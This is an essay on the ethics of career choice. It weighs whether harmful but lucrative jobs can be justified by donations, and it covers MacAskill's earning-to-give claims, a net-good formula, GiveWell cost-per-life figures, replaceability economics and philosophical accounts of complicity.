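# Harm versus benefit in career choice: can a person's work be judged by its net good?

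## What a job does to other people, and how its harms and benefits are added up

The ethics of career choice, a branch of practical ethics, asks how people should choose their work given what it does to others. One problem is how to judge jobs that harm some people but give the worker money or influence to help others. For example, a tobacco executive can pay for malaria nets, and a trader whose bets make the price of wheat swing can give the profits to people who go hungry. People often judge such jobs by subtracting the harm from the good. Philosophers disagree about how much this settles, because many think that causing harm counts for more than doing an equal amount of good.

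### Sophie's choice

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) observed that a career takes up more than 80,000 hours, yet philosophers had written very little about how to choose one. Most of what they had written concerned whether a person may choose a career that is not altruistic at all. MacAskill wanted to know which altruistic career is best, and he used the example of an imaginary graduate, Sophie, who has two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year. Or she can take a job with expected earnings of $150,000 a year, give two thirds of that to the best charities she knows of, and live on the other $50,000. Her standard of living is the same either way, so the two offers differ only in their effects on other people.

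On what MacAskill calls the common-sense view, Sophie should become the charity doctor. People who hold this view see charity work as the standard example of an ethical career, alongside social work and state-school teaching, usually because such jobs "make a difference". MacAskill accepted that reason but denied that it supports choosing the charity job. The $100,000 that Sophie could donate from the lucrative job would pay two charity doctors at the salary she would have earned as one. She could also give to any cause, not just the one a single charity works on. This matters a lot if programmes differ as widely as estimated by the Disease Control Priorities Project, a survey of health spending in poor countries, which found that the best health programmes did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. A donor can also change causes when the evidence changes, which a doctor thirty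 years into the work can hardly do. And charity jobs attract many applicants. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor and the next applicant would save nine, she adds only one life a week by taking the post, whereas hardly anyone who took the lucrative job in her place would donate as much as she would.

MacAskill multiplied these considerations together. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done as a charity worker would have happened without her. Two times ten, divided by one half, is 40, so he estimated that the donor would make 40 times as much difference. He described his inputs as conservative, but the largest factor, ten, assumes that Sophie would work for an ordinary charity and donate to an outstanding one. If an outstanding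 charity offers her a job, that factor drops to one and the advantage shrinks from 40 to 4.

MacAskill used these arguments to support what he called the Weak Claim, that it is typically ethically preferable to give through a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work for a charity. His examples of innocuous careers include engineering, pharmacy, flying aeroplanes and actuarial work. He then defended a Strong Claim, that it is often ethically preferable to give through a higher-paid but "morally controversial" career than through a lower-paid innocuous one. His examples of controversial careers were jobs in petrochemical companies, jobs in the arms industry, and speculation in wheat that disrupts the lives of the global poor. Such jobs can pay more because fewer people want to do controversial work. MacAskill did not extend the claim to careers he called reprehensible, such as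 those of the hit man or the child trafficker. He thought that the moral reasons against these were much stronger, that a decent person could scarcely bring themselves to do the work, and that anyone who did would risk discrediting the idea of working in order to give.

The line between innocuous and controversial careers depends on a division in moral theory. Consequentialists hold that only the goodness of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. A consequentialist with a job offer ultimately cares only about how things will go if she accepts, compared with how they will go if she declines. Non-consequentialists hold that other things also count, such as people's rights or the difference between causing a harm and allowing one. Few of them are indifferent to outcomes, and most would break a promise to save a life. MacAskill calls a career innocuous if there is no strong non-consequentialist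 reason against it, and controversial if there typically is one. Consequentialists and non-consequentialists can therefore agree fairly easily about how to rank innocuous careers, because these differ almost entirely in their outcomes. They are likely to disagree about controversial careers, and the Strong Claim needs much more defence than the Weak one.

MacAskill limited both claims. He ranked careers only by the strength of the altruistic reasons for them, leaving aside what anyone has a duty to do and what a person should do once her own interests also count. He did not think that everyone should earn money to give away, since somebody has to do the charity work. His conclusion also depends on great inequality. He cited figures that put the richest tenth's share of world income at 57 per cent, and said his argument would fail in a world where the rich already shared their wealth with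 the poor.

Taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income is now called earning to give. 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that MacAskill helped to found, has become more cautious about it than he was in 2013. Its guide *Earning to give* confines the term to jobs that the worker believes to be morally neutral or positive, with donations of typically 20 to 50 per cent of salary, which excludes the careers in the Strong Claim. The organisation also no longer thinks that earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, a position somewhat at odds with the Weak Claim. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who earned $250,000 and gave away half, nearly twice the $65,000 salary of the non-profit chief executive with whom the guide compares him. But 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that Kaufman did more good than he could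 have done in the non-profit sector, because there may have been no good chief executive who lacked funding. In 2022 Kaufman left Google for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics, and he now expects to do most of his good through the work itself.

### The parts of the sum

A job affects other people in several ways, and people who argue about harmful jobs sometimes have different effects in mind. Most obviously, the work itself affects them, as when a cigarette marketer's campaigns bring in new smokers or a nurse's shifts keep patients alive. Direct harm is harm caused by the work itself, not by the worker's pay, donations or influence. A job also affects others through its pay, which matters to strangers mainly when the worker gives some of it away.

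A job can also let someone do good through influence, without donating any money, and some people take a job only for that reason. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, from 80,000 Hours, includes the cases of a person who works on a factory farm to make the conditions less bad and one who joins a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology to raise the alarm if something goes wrong.

People also set an example by the jobs they take. Someone who joins a harmful firm makes it a little more acceptable for others to join, and most of those others will keep their salaries rather than donate them. 80,000 Hours expects this effect to be largest when the choice is unusual and the person has a public platform. The example can also do good, since giving away half a salary is much rarer than working in a bank, and colleagues may copy the giving. A worker's reputation also affects friends and allies.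 Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours once featured him in its guide. The exchange collapsed, billions of dollars of customers' money went missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Besides the depositors' losses, 80,000 Hours lists possible damage to the reputation of the causes he supported and of earning to give in general. Such effects are hard to quantify, but they were clearly substantial in his case.

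The net good of taking a job is all the benefits that follow from taking it, minus all the harms, compared with what would have happened otherwise. As a formula:

N = (W − R) + D + I

W is the effect of the worker's work on other people, and R is the effect a replacement's work would have had. D is the effect of the worker's donations beyond what the replacement would have given. I covers indirect effects through influence, example and reputation. Harms count as negative numbers. R belongs in the formula because someone else would often do much the same work if this person declined. Philosophers call this replaceability, and they dispute how much it excuses. N compares taking the job with turning it down. A person with two offers has to work out N for both, because a harmful job with a positive N may still do less good than the other job.

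Adding these terms requires a common unit. For effects on health, the usual unit is the healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health. It can be used to compare deaths at different ages, and illness with death. A child who dies at two and would otherwise have lived in good health to 62 loses 60 healthy life-years. A smoker who dies at 70 instead of 80 loses at most ten. Someone who lives for ten years with a disease that takes away a fifth of full health loses two. Health economists measure healthy time gained in quality-adjusted life-years and healthy time lost in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. It is not obvious how to express a pensioner's loss to fraud or a hen's suffering in either unit. Anyone adding up a job's effects must choose a rate for converting such harms or leave them out, and leaving them out will make some jobs look better than they are.

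An invented case shows how the terms combine. Nadia can become a sales manager at a firm whose solvent damages the lungs of the people who use it. Her sales would cost those people 30 healthy life-years every year. The next applicant sells a little less well and would cost them 24. Nadia would donate $11,000 a year, where the other applicant would donate nothing, and her money would save two young children, each of whom gains 50 healthy life-years. Her presence would also make the firm look more respectable and draw in a former classmate, with a further loss of ten. So:

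N = (−30 − (−24)) + 100 + (−10) = −6 + 100 − 10 = 84

Nadia's net good, N, is 84 healthy life-years a year. If the firm could not have filled the post without her, R would be zero and N would fall to 60. In any year she keeps the job but donates nothing, N is −16. Whether her work does net good therefore depends on her keeping a private promise to donate for decades, among colleagues who mostly spend what they earn. To reduce the risk that donors stop giving, MacAskill suggested that they announce their intentions publicly or even bind themselves by a legal deed.

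The figure of 30 would be the hardest to find in real life. The sum requires the marginal harm, which is the difference that one more worker makes. Dividing the total harm that a firm or an industry does by its number of employees gives only the average harm per worker. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees causes the public to lose 5,000 healthy life-years a year, an average of five per employee. The marginal harm of hiring another receptionist may be close to nothing, while a marketing director who opens up a new country could add hundreds to the total. Jobs vary across an industry too. The American financial sector employs some six million people, as 80,000 Hours points out, in jobs that range from computer support and legal compliance to trading, so an average across all of them is a poor guide to any one job.

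### What it costs to save a life

The distinction between average and marginal also applies to donations. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) illustrates it with an imaginary mosquito net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

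GiveWell's estimates for the four charities it recommends most highly are averages over the grants it directed to them from 2022 to 2024:

| Charity | What the money buys | Cost of one | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | A year's vitamin A supplements for a child | $2 | $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | A full course of preventive malaria medicine for a child | $7 | $4,000 |
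| New Incentives | Vaccination of an infant who would otherwise have gone without | $146 | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | A mosquito net treated with insecticide | $6 | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a net because most of the people who sleep under the nets would have survived without them. At these prices, one life is saved for roughly every 900 nets. Vitamin A, the cheapest option, has slightly weaker support than the others. In *Our Top Charities*, GiveWell rates its evidence as very strong but notes that results vary between studies, and it gives the other three programmes its highest rating. Costs also vary within a single charity. Of two grants GiveWell made to Malaria Consortium in March 2024, it expected the one for Borno in Nigeria to save lives at around $3,500 each and the one for Togo at $6,500.

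These are the latest figures, and they probably understate the future cost of saving a life. GiveWell expects its future grants to become less cost-effective, and quickly so if its funding grows fast, as it is now doing. On 30 November 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures added $3.5 billion to their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, an average of $1.5 billion a year. By comparison, GiveWell directed $427 million from all its donors in the year covered by its *Metrics Report 2025*. Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that more funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness" of the grants, though he still expects GiveWell to find many more good opportunities than it can pay for. Someone who plans to justify thirty years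 of harmful work by thirty years of donations should not assume that saving a life will continue to cost $5,500.

Some charities report a cost per healthy life-year instead. The Life You Can Save's *impact report 2025* gives an average of $100 per DALY averted for the health programmes the charity supports. At that rate, Nadia's $11,000 would buy 110 healthy life-years, close to the 100 in the example.

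At GiveWell's prices, Sophie's $100,000 would save between 18 and 28 lives a year. In MacAskill's own illustration, a doctor saves ten lives a week where her replacement would save nine, so she adds about 52 lives a year. A donor would have to give between $182,000 and $286,000 a year to match her. On these figures, the charity job saves more lives than Sophie's donation. MacAskill used ten and nine only to explain the reasoning, and a doctor who saved 500 people a year would be extraordinary. Still, the Weak Claim is about quantities, and it will be true of only some graduates, depending on how much better they are than the next applicant and how much they can earn.

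### Why neither "do no harm" nor the sum is enough

No career satisfies the older rule "do no harm", though many people would rather follow it than add up harms and benefits. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a doctor. Every doctor makes mistakes, and over a career a patient may well die because the doctor had slept too little or could have studied harder. The death may be the doctor's own fault, and the doctor could have foreseen on the first day of medical school that something like it might happen, yet hardly anyone concludes that it is wrong to become a doctor. Vegans who give up meat for the sake of animals still eat grain, and harvesting it kills field mice. A person could minimize harm by living alone in the woods, but they would also give up nearly every chance to help anyone, and few people regard that as the most ethical life available.

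A defender of the rule can reply that it was never about harms of this kind, since the patient agreed to treatment knowing that doctors err, and the farmer is not trying to kill mice. That reply is fair, but it changes the rule from "do no harm" to "do no wrongful harm". The defender then has to explain what makes a harm wrongful, and consent and intention evidently play some part in that.

In *How Should Career Choice Ethics Address Ignorance-Related Harms?*, du Buisson gives harm priority in a different way, by proposing that people look for the career that does the least harm. She thinks advisers in the tradition of 80,000 Hours have overlooked the damage that privileged people do through ignorance of other people's lives. One of her examples is a set of American policies that made arrest mandatory when police answered calls about domestic violence. Studies later found that violence against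 white women had fallen while violence against women of colour had risen. Du Buisson estimates such harm by multiplying its severity by the number of people a career affects, which counts against powerful positions. But the benefits of a good decision also grow with the number of people affected, so a post's reach alone doesn't show that a person should refuse it. Du Buisson allows for this when she discusses a candidate for health minister, who she thinks should stand aside for someone equally able who understands the people affected better, but should accept if the other contenders would do more harm. This approach compares the choice with what would otherwise happen, much as the formula does, and she grants that real decisions will mix her approach with the search for the most good.

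So some weighing of harm against benefit seems unavoidable, and a job with a negative total is easy to judge because consequentialists and their opponents can both reject it. A positive total is harder to interpret. Suppose a surgeon kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients who would otherwise die. The net gain is four lives, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon acts wrongly. If someone instead tells a lie to save three people's lives, the total is also positive, and almost everyone approves. 80,000 Hours uses these cases to distinguish jobs whose harm breaks a moral rule that the benefits do not override from jobs whose harm does not, where large donations outweigh the harm in both. The formula for net good cannot make this distinction because it includes the amount of harm but not how the harm comes about.

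Consequentialists can say that the surgeon's sum is incomplete, because people who feared for their organs would stay away from hospitals, and that the total would be negative if every indirect effect were included. On this account, a bad verdict calls for a fuller count, and indirect effects, the term I, deserve far more attention than people tempted by a large salary usually give them. Non-consequentialists reply that the killing would be wrong even if nobody ever found out and the total really were plus four, because the victim had a right to life, which is not a quantity to add to the total. In practice, 80,000 Hours gives weight to both answers. Its default advice, in an article that MacAskill co-wrote, is not to take a career for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm. It allows exceptions, and the dispute is over what could justify one. The open questions are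 what could still make it wrong to take a job whose net good is positive after an honest count of its indirect effects, and how much good it would take to make it right.

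## Whether it matters that someone else would do the job

People who defend harmful jobs rely heavily on R, the formula's term for what a replacement would have done. They argue that turning the job down protects nobody if somebody else would run the same plant or sell the same product. MacAskill used this reasoning to support his Strong Claim, with an engineer at a petrochemical company as his main example.

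### The petrochemical engineer

Suppose that the company adds to the world's carbon dioxide emissions and so speeds up climate change. It would also pay Sophie more than any other employer, and she would give the extra money away. MacAskill's argument for taking the job can be put in five steps:

1. If Sophie declines, someone else will take the job, and the company will emit at least as much as it would have with her.
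2. So nobody is worse off if she accepts.
3. She would donate money that the other engineer would have kept, so the people who receive it are better off.
4. The harm done in a job counts against taking it only if taking it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So the harm gives Sophie no reason to refuse, and the donations give her a good reason to accept.

MacAskill thought Sophie might even reduce the company's emissions, since she cares about climate change and the typical petroleum engineer does not. He also argued that if the worst-off people in the world understood the situation, every one of them would ask her to take the job, because they would have some chance of gaining from her donations and no risk of losing anything.

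He chose the example well, because carbon dioxide does a little harm to everyone in the world no matter who emits it, so a replacement's emissions would hurt the same people as Sophie's. In most harmful work, who gets hurt depends on who does the job. A wheat speculator, for example, makes different trades from the person who would otherwise have had her job, and so hurts different people. MacAskill conceded that some of them would have been safe if she had not taken the job, but he defended her work on the ground that the harm is only a side effect.

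He compared the engineer's situation to a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. Jim, a foreigner, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives to punish protests against the government. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one captive himself, but if Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The man Jim would shoot would die anyway, so shooting him would make nobody worse off and would save nineteen people.

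Williams meant the case as a criticism of utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Yet he supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should kill, but added that this "is not to be found out just by asking the utilitarian's questions". He objected that the utilitarian's comparison of one death with twenty makes the choice look easy and leaves out why it should trouble Jim that he would be the one to kill. For MacAskill, the important point is that even a leading critic of utilitarianism accepted the killing.

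The two cases differ in how much the person knows. Jim can see the soldiers with their rifles raised, but Sophie has to guess what would happen in the labour market without her, and she could easily be wrong.

### How many jobs one more worker creates

MacAskill's argument assumes that the number of engineers is fixed, so Sophie can only take a job that somebody else would have filled. Economists would not usually assume this. When more people want to work in an industry, wages there fall a little and employers can afford to hire more people. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the standard model of supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs result, on average, when one more person joins a field.

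The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a change in wages. The elasticity of labour demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of people they want to hire when wages fall by 1 per cent. The elasticity of labour supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when wages fall by 1 per cent. Ignoring minus signs, one more willing worker raises employment by:

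e_d / (e_d + e_s)

Suppose an industry employs 10,000 people, e_d is 0.5 and e_s is 2. Another 100 people, or 1 per cent, now join. Wages fall by 0.4 per cent, which is enough for new jobs and departures together to make room for them. Employers add 0.2 per cent to their staff, or 20 jobs, and 0.8 per cent of the workers, or 80 people, leave the industry. Each newcomer has therefore created 0.2 jobs on average, which matches the formula (0.5 / 2.5). If the two elasticities were equal, each would create 0.5 jobs.

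These fractions can decide whether a job does net good. Suppose an engineer's work takes 30 healthy life-years from other people each year, her donations give back ten, and the people she displaces find harmless work. If she adds 0.2 of a job, she adds six healthy life-years of harm, for a net gain of four. If she adds half a job, she adds 15, for a net loss of five.

One applicant can change the size of an industry, although this may seem absurd because no company changes its plans when wages fall by a fraction of a cent. 80,000 Hours points out that if a thousand extra workers would change how many people companies hire, each has on average a thousandth of that effect. Most of them change nothing, but a few arrive just as a company decides it can afford another post. A figure of 0.2 can therefore mean a one-in-five chance of adding a whole job.

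Derek Parfit (1984) counted ignoring small chances of this kind as one of the errors in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each of many components has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. A small chance must be counted at its true size when many people may suffer or many people will take the same risk.

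The number of extra jobs varies a great deal from one field to another. 80,000 Hours offers these tentative estimates:

| Type of job | Example | Extra jobs per extra worker |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing body or the state caps the number of places | Trainee barristers and doctors in Britain | About 0 |
| A minimum wage keeps pay above the market level | Garment work in Asia | 0 |
| Workers can easily move to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 |
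| Demand and supply are about equally responsive | Qualified doctors in Britain | About 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field to others | Charities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Employers cannot find enough suitable people | GiveWell, the trading firm Jane Street | Close to 1 |

The estimates rest mostly on reasoning about each field, because economists have measured few of the elasticities and disagree about those. One study of nurses put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a supply elasticity of 3.8 would mean 0.12 extra jobs per nurse, and one of 0.1 would mean 0.83. The model also counts jobs rather than output, and a company can respond to cheaper labour by lengthening its existing employees' hours.

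Even so, the model seriously weakens MacAskill's argument, which depends on the extra harm being zero. If Sophie adds even a fifth of a job, people who will never receive her donations face slightly more climate change because she accepted. The poorest people in the world might still want her to take the job, since they stand to gain far more from her donations than they would lose. But they would be accepting a risk, and people in rich countries would bear a risk with nothing in return. Sophie therefore has to weigh harm against good unless she can cut the company's emissions by more than her arrival adds to them, which would restore the claim that nobody is worse off.

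There is also some tension between MacAskill's beliefs that controversial jobs pay more because fewer people want them and that plenty of people are waiting to take them. Both can be true, since high pay can attract many applicants. But if an industry has to pay extra because people object to its work, each refusal raises its costs a little more, and some of the harm will not happen.

### The chain of replacements

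The people who leave the industry also have to work somewhere. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, rejected what he called the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker only with her immediate replacement. If Sophie takes the engineering job, the engineer who would have had it takes another, displacing someone who moves to a third, and so on. Todd called this the Iteration Effect and argued that a proper account has to include every step in the chain.

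The chain of displacement can make a harmful job look better or worse. If the displaced engineer goes to build wind farms, Sophie has done some good by taking the job he would have had. If he goes to a rival oil company, displacing him may have achieved nothing, and if he would have been an unusually careful engineer at the first company, the benefit of that care is lost too. Todd nevertheless held that these consequences, worked out properly, usually settle which career is ethically preferable. He thought they often outweigh both moral rules against doing harm and the bad example a harmful job sets.

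Todd was much more cautious three years later, in 2015, when he published 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. In it he apologised for the organisation's early handling of the idea. It had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd now stressed that replaceability shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Even if the true effect is half the apparent one, a job that appears to do a great deal of harm would still do a lot.

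Todd gave several reasons to expect the true effect of taking a job to be substantial. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets an offer is the employer's first choice, and may be much better at the job than the next candidate. In a harmful job, that extra skill does more harm, because a talented cigarette marketer sells more cigarettes. Todd advised people who rely on replaceability to research the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what would happen if they said no. This is sensible advice, and someone who plans to spend thirty years in a harmful industry has little excuse for ignoring it.

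### Responsible without making a difference

In some jobs the argument's factual claim will be close to the truth, because the number of posts is fixed and the next applicant would do exactly the same work. But an example from 80,000 Hours suggests that changing nothing does not make a worker innocent. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. The victim would have died anyway, like the captive whom Jim kills, but shooting the hitman's victim first saves nobody, whereas Jim saves nineteen people by shooting.

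Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter, have particular trouble with such cases. As Shelly Kagan (2011) described the problem, if enough people do a certain thing the results are bad, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does it. Consequentialism then appears to give nobody a reason to stop.

Jonathan Glover, who was sympathetic to consequentialism, discussed the problem in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which the Polish journal *Etyka* republished in translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He described a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, much like the chemist George in another of Williams's examples. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Glover saw that the same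 excuse would cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs too.

Glover thought people confuse making a very small difference with making none. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, obviously harming that villager. A week later the bandits feel some scruples and change their method. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has done no harm, although the villagers have again lost all their lunch.

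Glover proposed the principle of divisibility to avoid that conclusion. When a harm comes in degrees, and a hundred acts together make a noticeable difference, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm rather than as zero. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, and on Glover's principle she is responsible for that fraction. He treated voting differently because a candidate who is going to win by a thousand votes gains nothing from one more, so there is no harm or benefit to divide.

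The principle works well against a worker who says her part in a huge industry is too small to matter, but not against the weapons scientist, because the same research would go ahead without him. In the scientist's case, Glover looked for other consequences. The scientist could spend his time on useful research, which the other candidates might not do. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job only complains about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against such research without being a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, the habit of deception may spread to the rest of his life, and he may become so disgusted with himself that he gives up on morality altogether.

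Glover admitted that such effects will not always settle the matter. If the scientist has no influence among his colleagues, a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work, the balance may favour taking the job. So Glover thought that a worker whose choice makes no difference does nothing wrong, but that few workers are in that position.

Many people would refuse the job even then. Glover traced their attitude to a line from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He objected that people who live by this principle keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen captives die whom he could have saved. Glover thought we could admire the character of someone who cannot bring himself to kill and still think he chose wrongly. He also thought people drawn to the principle often confuse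 judging a person with judging an act.

Parfit accepted one half of the replaceability argument and rejected the other. He illustrated the half he accepted with a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save the miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift, but five are available. The fifth could go elsewhere and save ten other people. If all five stay, those ten die unnecessarily. Yet if each rescuer claims an equal share of the rescue, each is credited with saving twenty lives, so staying seems better than leaving to save ten. Parfit concluded that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it, and harms them only if they would have been better off without it.

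He then described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. By Parfit's definition neither harms the man, since the other person's shot would have killed him anyway. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit therefore held that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This contradicts the moral step in the argument about Sophie, that harm counts against a job only if taking it leaves someone worse off.

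But Parfit's principle doesn't obviously condemn Sophie. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thought that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. He defined the group who together cause a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. X could have prevented the death by himself, so the group includes only X, not Y.

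If the directors of the petrochemical company could stop its emissions alone, then on this definition they are the group who do the harm. Sophie, whose refusal would not stop any emissions and whose salary saves lives, is in much the same position as Y. But if the shareholders would replace any directors who tried to stop the emissions, the group might have to include everyone who works for the company and everyone who would step in. Parfit recognised that there is sometimes no single smallest group, and his definition gives no clear answer in such cases.

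Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) says that the mistake had been his own, and that consequentialists can explain these cases by looking at single acts. The explanation depends on what each person has reason to expect. If neither gunman knows about the other, each expects to kill a man who would otherwise live, and each is as much to blame as any murderer. If they planned it together, each made it more likely that the other would fire. If there is any chance that the other will hold back, each should hold back, since this cannot make things worse and might save the man. The only difficult case is a gunman who is certain that the other will shoot and played no part in persuading him. Parfit thought that even this gunman might deserve blame, depending on why he fired.

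This is probably the best consequentialist reply, and much of it applies to jobs. A worker is rarely certain that somebody else would do the same harm, and recruits encourage one another, as the gunmen did when they made their plan. But nothing is lost if the gunmen hold fire, whereas if Sophie refuses the job, the people her donations would have saved will die. Parfit's reply is a strong argument against taking a harmful job and spending the salary on oneself, but a much weaker one against taking it to give the money away.

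The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thought all of this put too much weight on the difference a person makes. In *Complicity* (2000), he discussed the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz held that each airman was nonetheless accountable for the destruction, because he intended to do his part in the raid. On this view, knowingly taking part in what a group does makes a person complicit, even if the result did not depend on them.

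By this standard, a replaceable engineer is accountable for some of what her company does, because she means to do her part in producing petrochemicals and knows the consequences. She cannot tell people whose homes have flooded that the emissions have nothing to do with her because somebody else would have done her job. Kutz's view explains why that excuse sounds poor to a victim. It is less helpful in deciding how much responsibility the engineer bears, since the company's receptionist also means to do her part.

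A consequentialist can accept much of this. Blaming people who take part in a harmful project is useful, because people who expect blame are slower to join the next one. But the consequentialist will deny that being accountable is in itself a reason to refuse. Suppose an airman could save a family by flying on a raid that would be equally destructive without him. If he refuses to fly to avoid sharing the guilt, the raid still destroys the city and the family also dies.

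In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to grade complicity. They argued that how much blame a contributor deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, whether she acted freely and knew what she was helping with, how much she contributed, and whether she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. To measure her contribution, they asked whether the wrong might have depended on it. Help that was certainly needed counts most, but unnecessary help still counts if it would have been needed had events gone another reasonably likely way.

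So replaceability reduces a worker's blame without removing it. An engineer who has a one-in-five chance of adding to the industry's work is complicit, but less so than one the company could not replace. If a dozen equally able people were certain to accept the same post, her contribution would be close to zero. Lepora and Goodin weighed a worker's knowledge and purpose separately, but their view of the size of her contribution was close to that of a consequentialist who multiplies each harm by its probability.

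They also denied that complicity settles what a person should do. One of their main examples is the refugee camps set up in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where men who had organised the killing controlled much of the aid. Doctors who stayed helped keep those men in power but also kept refugees alive. Lepora and Goodin held that such doctors are complicit in a wrong but may still be right to stay. A harmful job could be justified in the same way, but the worker would have to admit that it needed justifying. MacAskill's argument doesn't include that admission, because it holds that the harm gives Sophie no reason at all to refuse.

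### Discounting the harm and counting the donations

Critics suspect that people who earn to give dismiss the harm their jobs do because someone else would have done it, but take credit for every life their donations save. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, attributes this inconsistency partly to psychology. A banker who donates can feel wholly responsible for the good she does, while hardly feeling the blame for the harm, which she shares with thousands of colleagues. She can also look up roughly how many lives her money saves, but nobody publishes a figure for the lives her trades damage.

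MacAskill answers that he applies the same test to the harm and the benefit. The next engineer would also have emitted carbon dioxide, so most of the emissions would have happened without Sophie. That engineer would probably have donated little or nothing, which MacAskill thought typical of well-paid workers. 80,000 Hours kept this part of the argument when it retreated from the rest in 2015, arguing that very few people give away 30 per cent or more of what they earn.

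This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. If the replacement would do the harm but would not make the donations, it is right to discount the harm and count the donations. But the test has to go further than MacAskill took it, because another donor might have paid for the same mosquito nets, just as another engineer might have taken the same job. In that case Sophie's gift frees the other donor's money for something else, and she can claim only the good that money then does. This is a real possibility because large foundations already pay for much of the work of the best-known charities.

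Workers also have to count harms and benefits in the same way. If a banker divides the damage her bank does among all its employees, she should divide the lives saved among everyone who helped to save them, including the people who bought the nets, drove them to the villages and hung them up. Alternatively, she can ask what would have happened without her for both the harm and the benefit, as Parfit recommended. He showed with the miners that dividing a result into shares can lead people to do less good than they could, so the second method is better. But under that method, any extra damage that wouldn't have happened without her work counts fully against her, however large the bank is.

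The Oxford Uehiro Centre contributor made the more basic objection that the replaceability argument places no limit on what a person may do. A drug dealer could use it as easily as a banker, provided that another dealer would take his place and give less to charity. MacAskill excluded the worst careers partly because they would give philanthropy a bad name, but a job's reputation is a poor guide to how wrong the work is. Many people thought badly of bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, while drug traffickers in parts of Mexico and Colombia have won admiration by building schools and handing out money.

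In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a better dividing line. A hitman's work consists of violating people's rights, and it stays wrong no matter who else would do it. Bankers who keep within the law may cause harm indirectly, through a system that many people take part in, so it is reasonable to ask what difference one banker makes. The contributor replied with a case of ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison that is too small to kill alone but fatal combined with the others. The job seems just as vile as an ordinary murder, so doing only a tenth of the killing doesn't clear a worker of violating rights. Chappell's line could still hold if the poisoners are at fault because they mean to kill, since the banker doesn't mean to hurt anyone. The line would then depend on how a worker brings about a harm, and replaceability would excuse only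 harms that were not seriously wrong to cause in the first place.

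## Why causing harm may weigh more than failing to help

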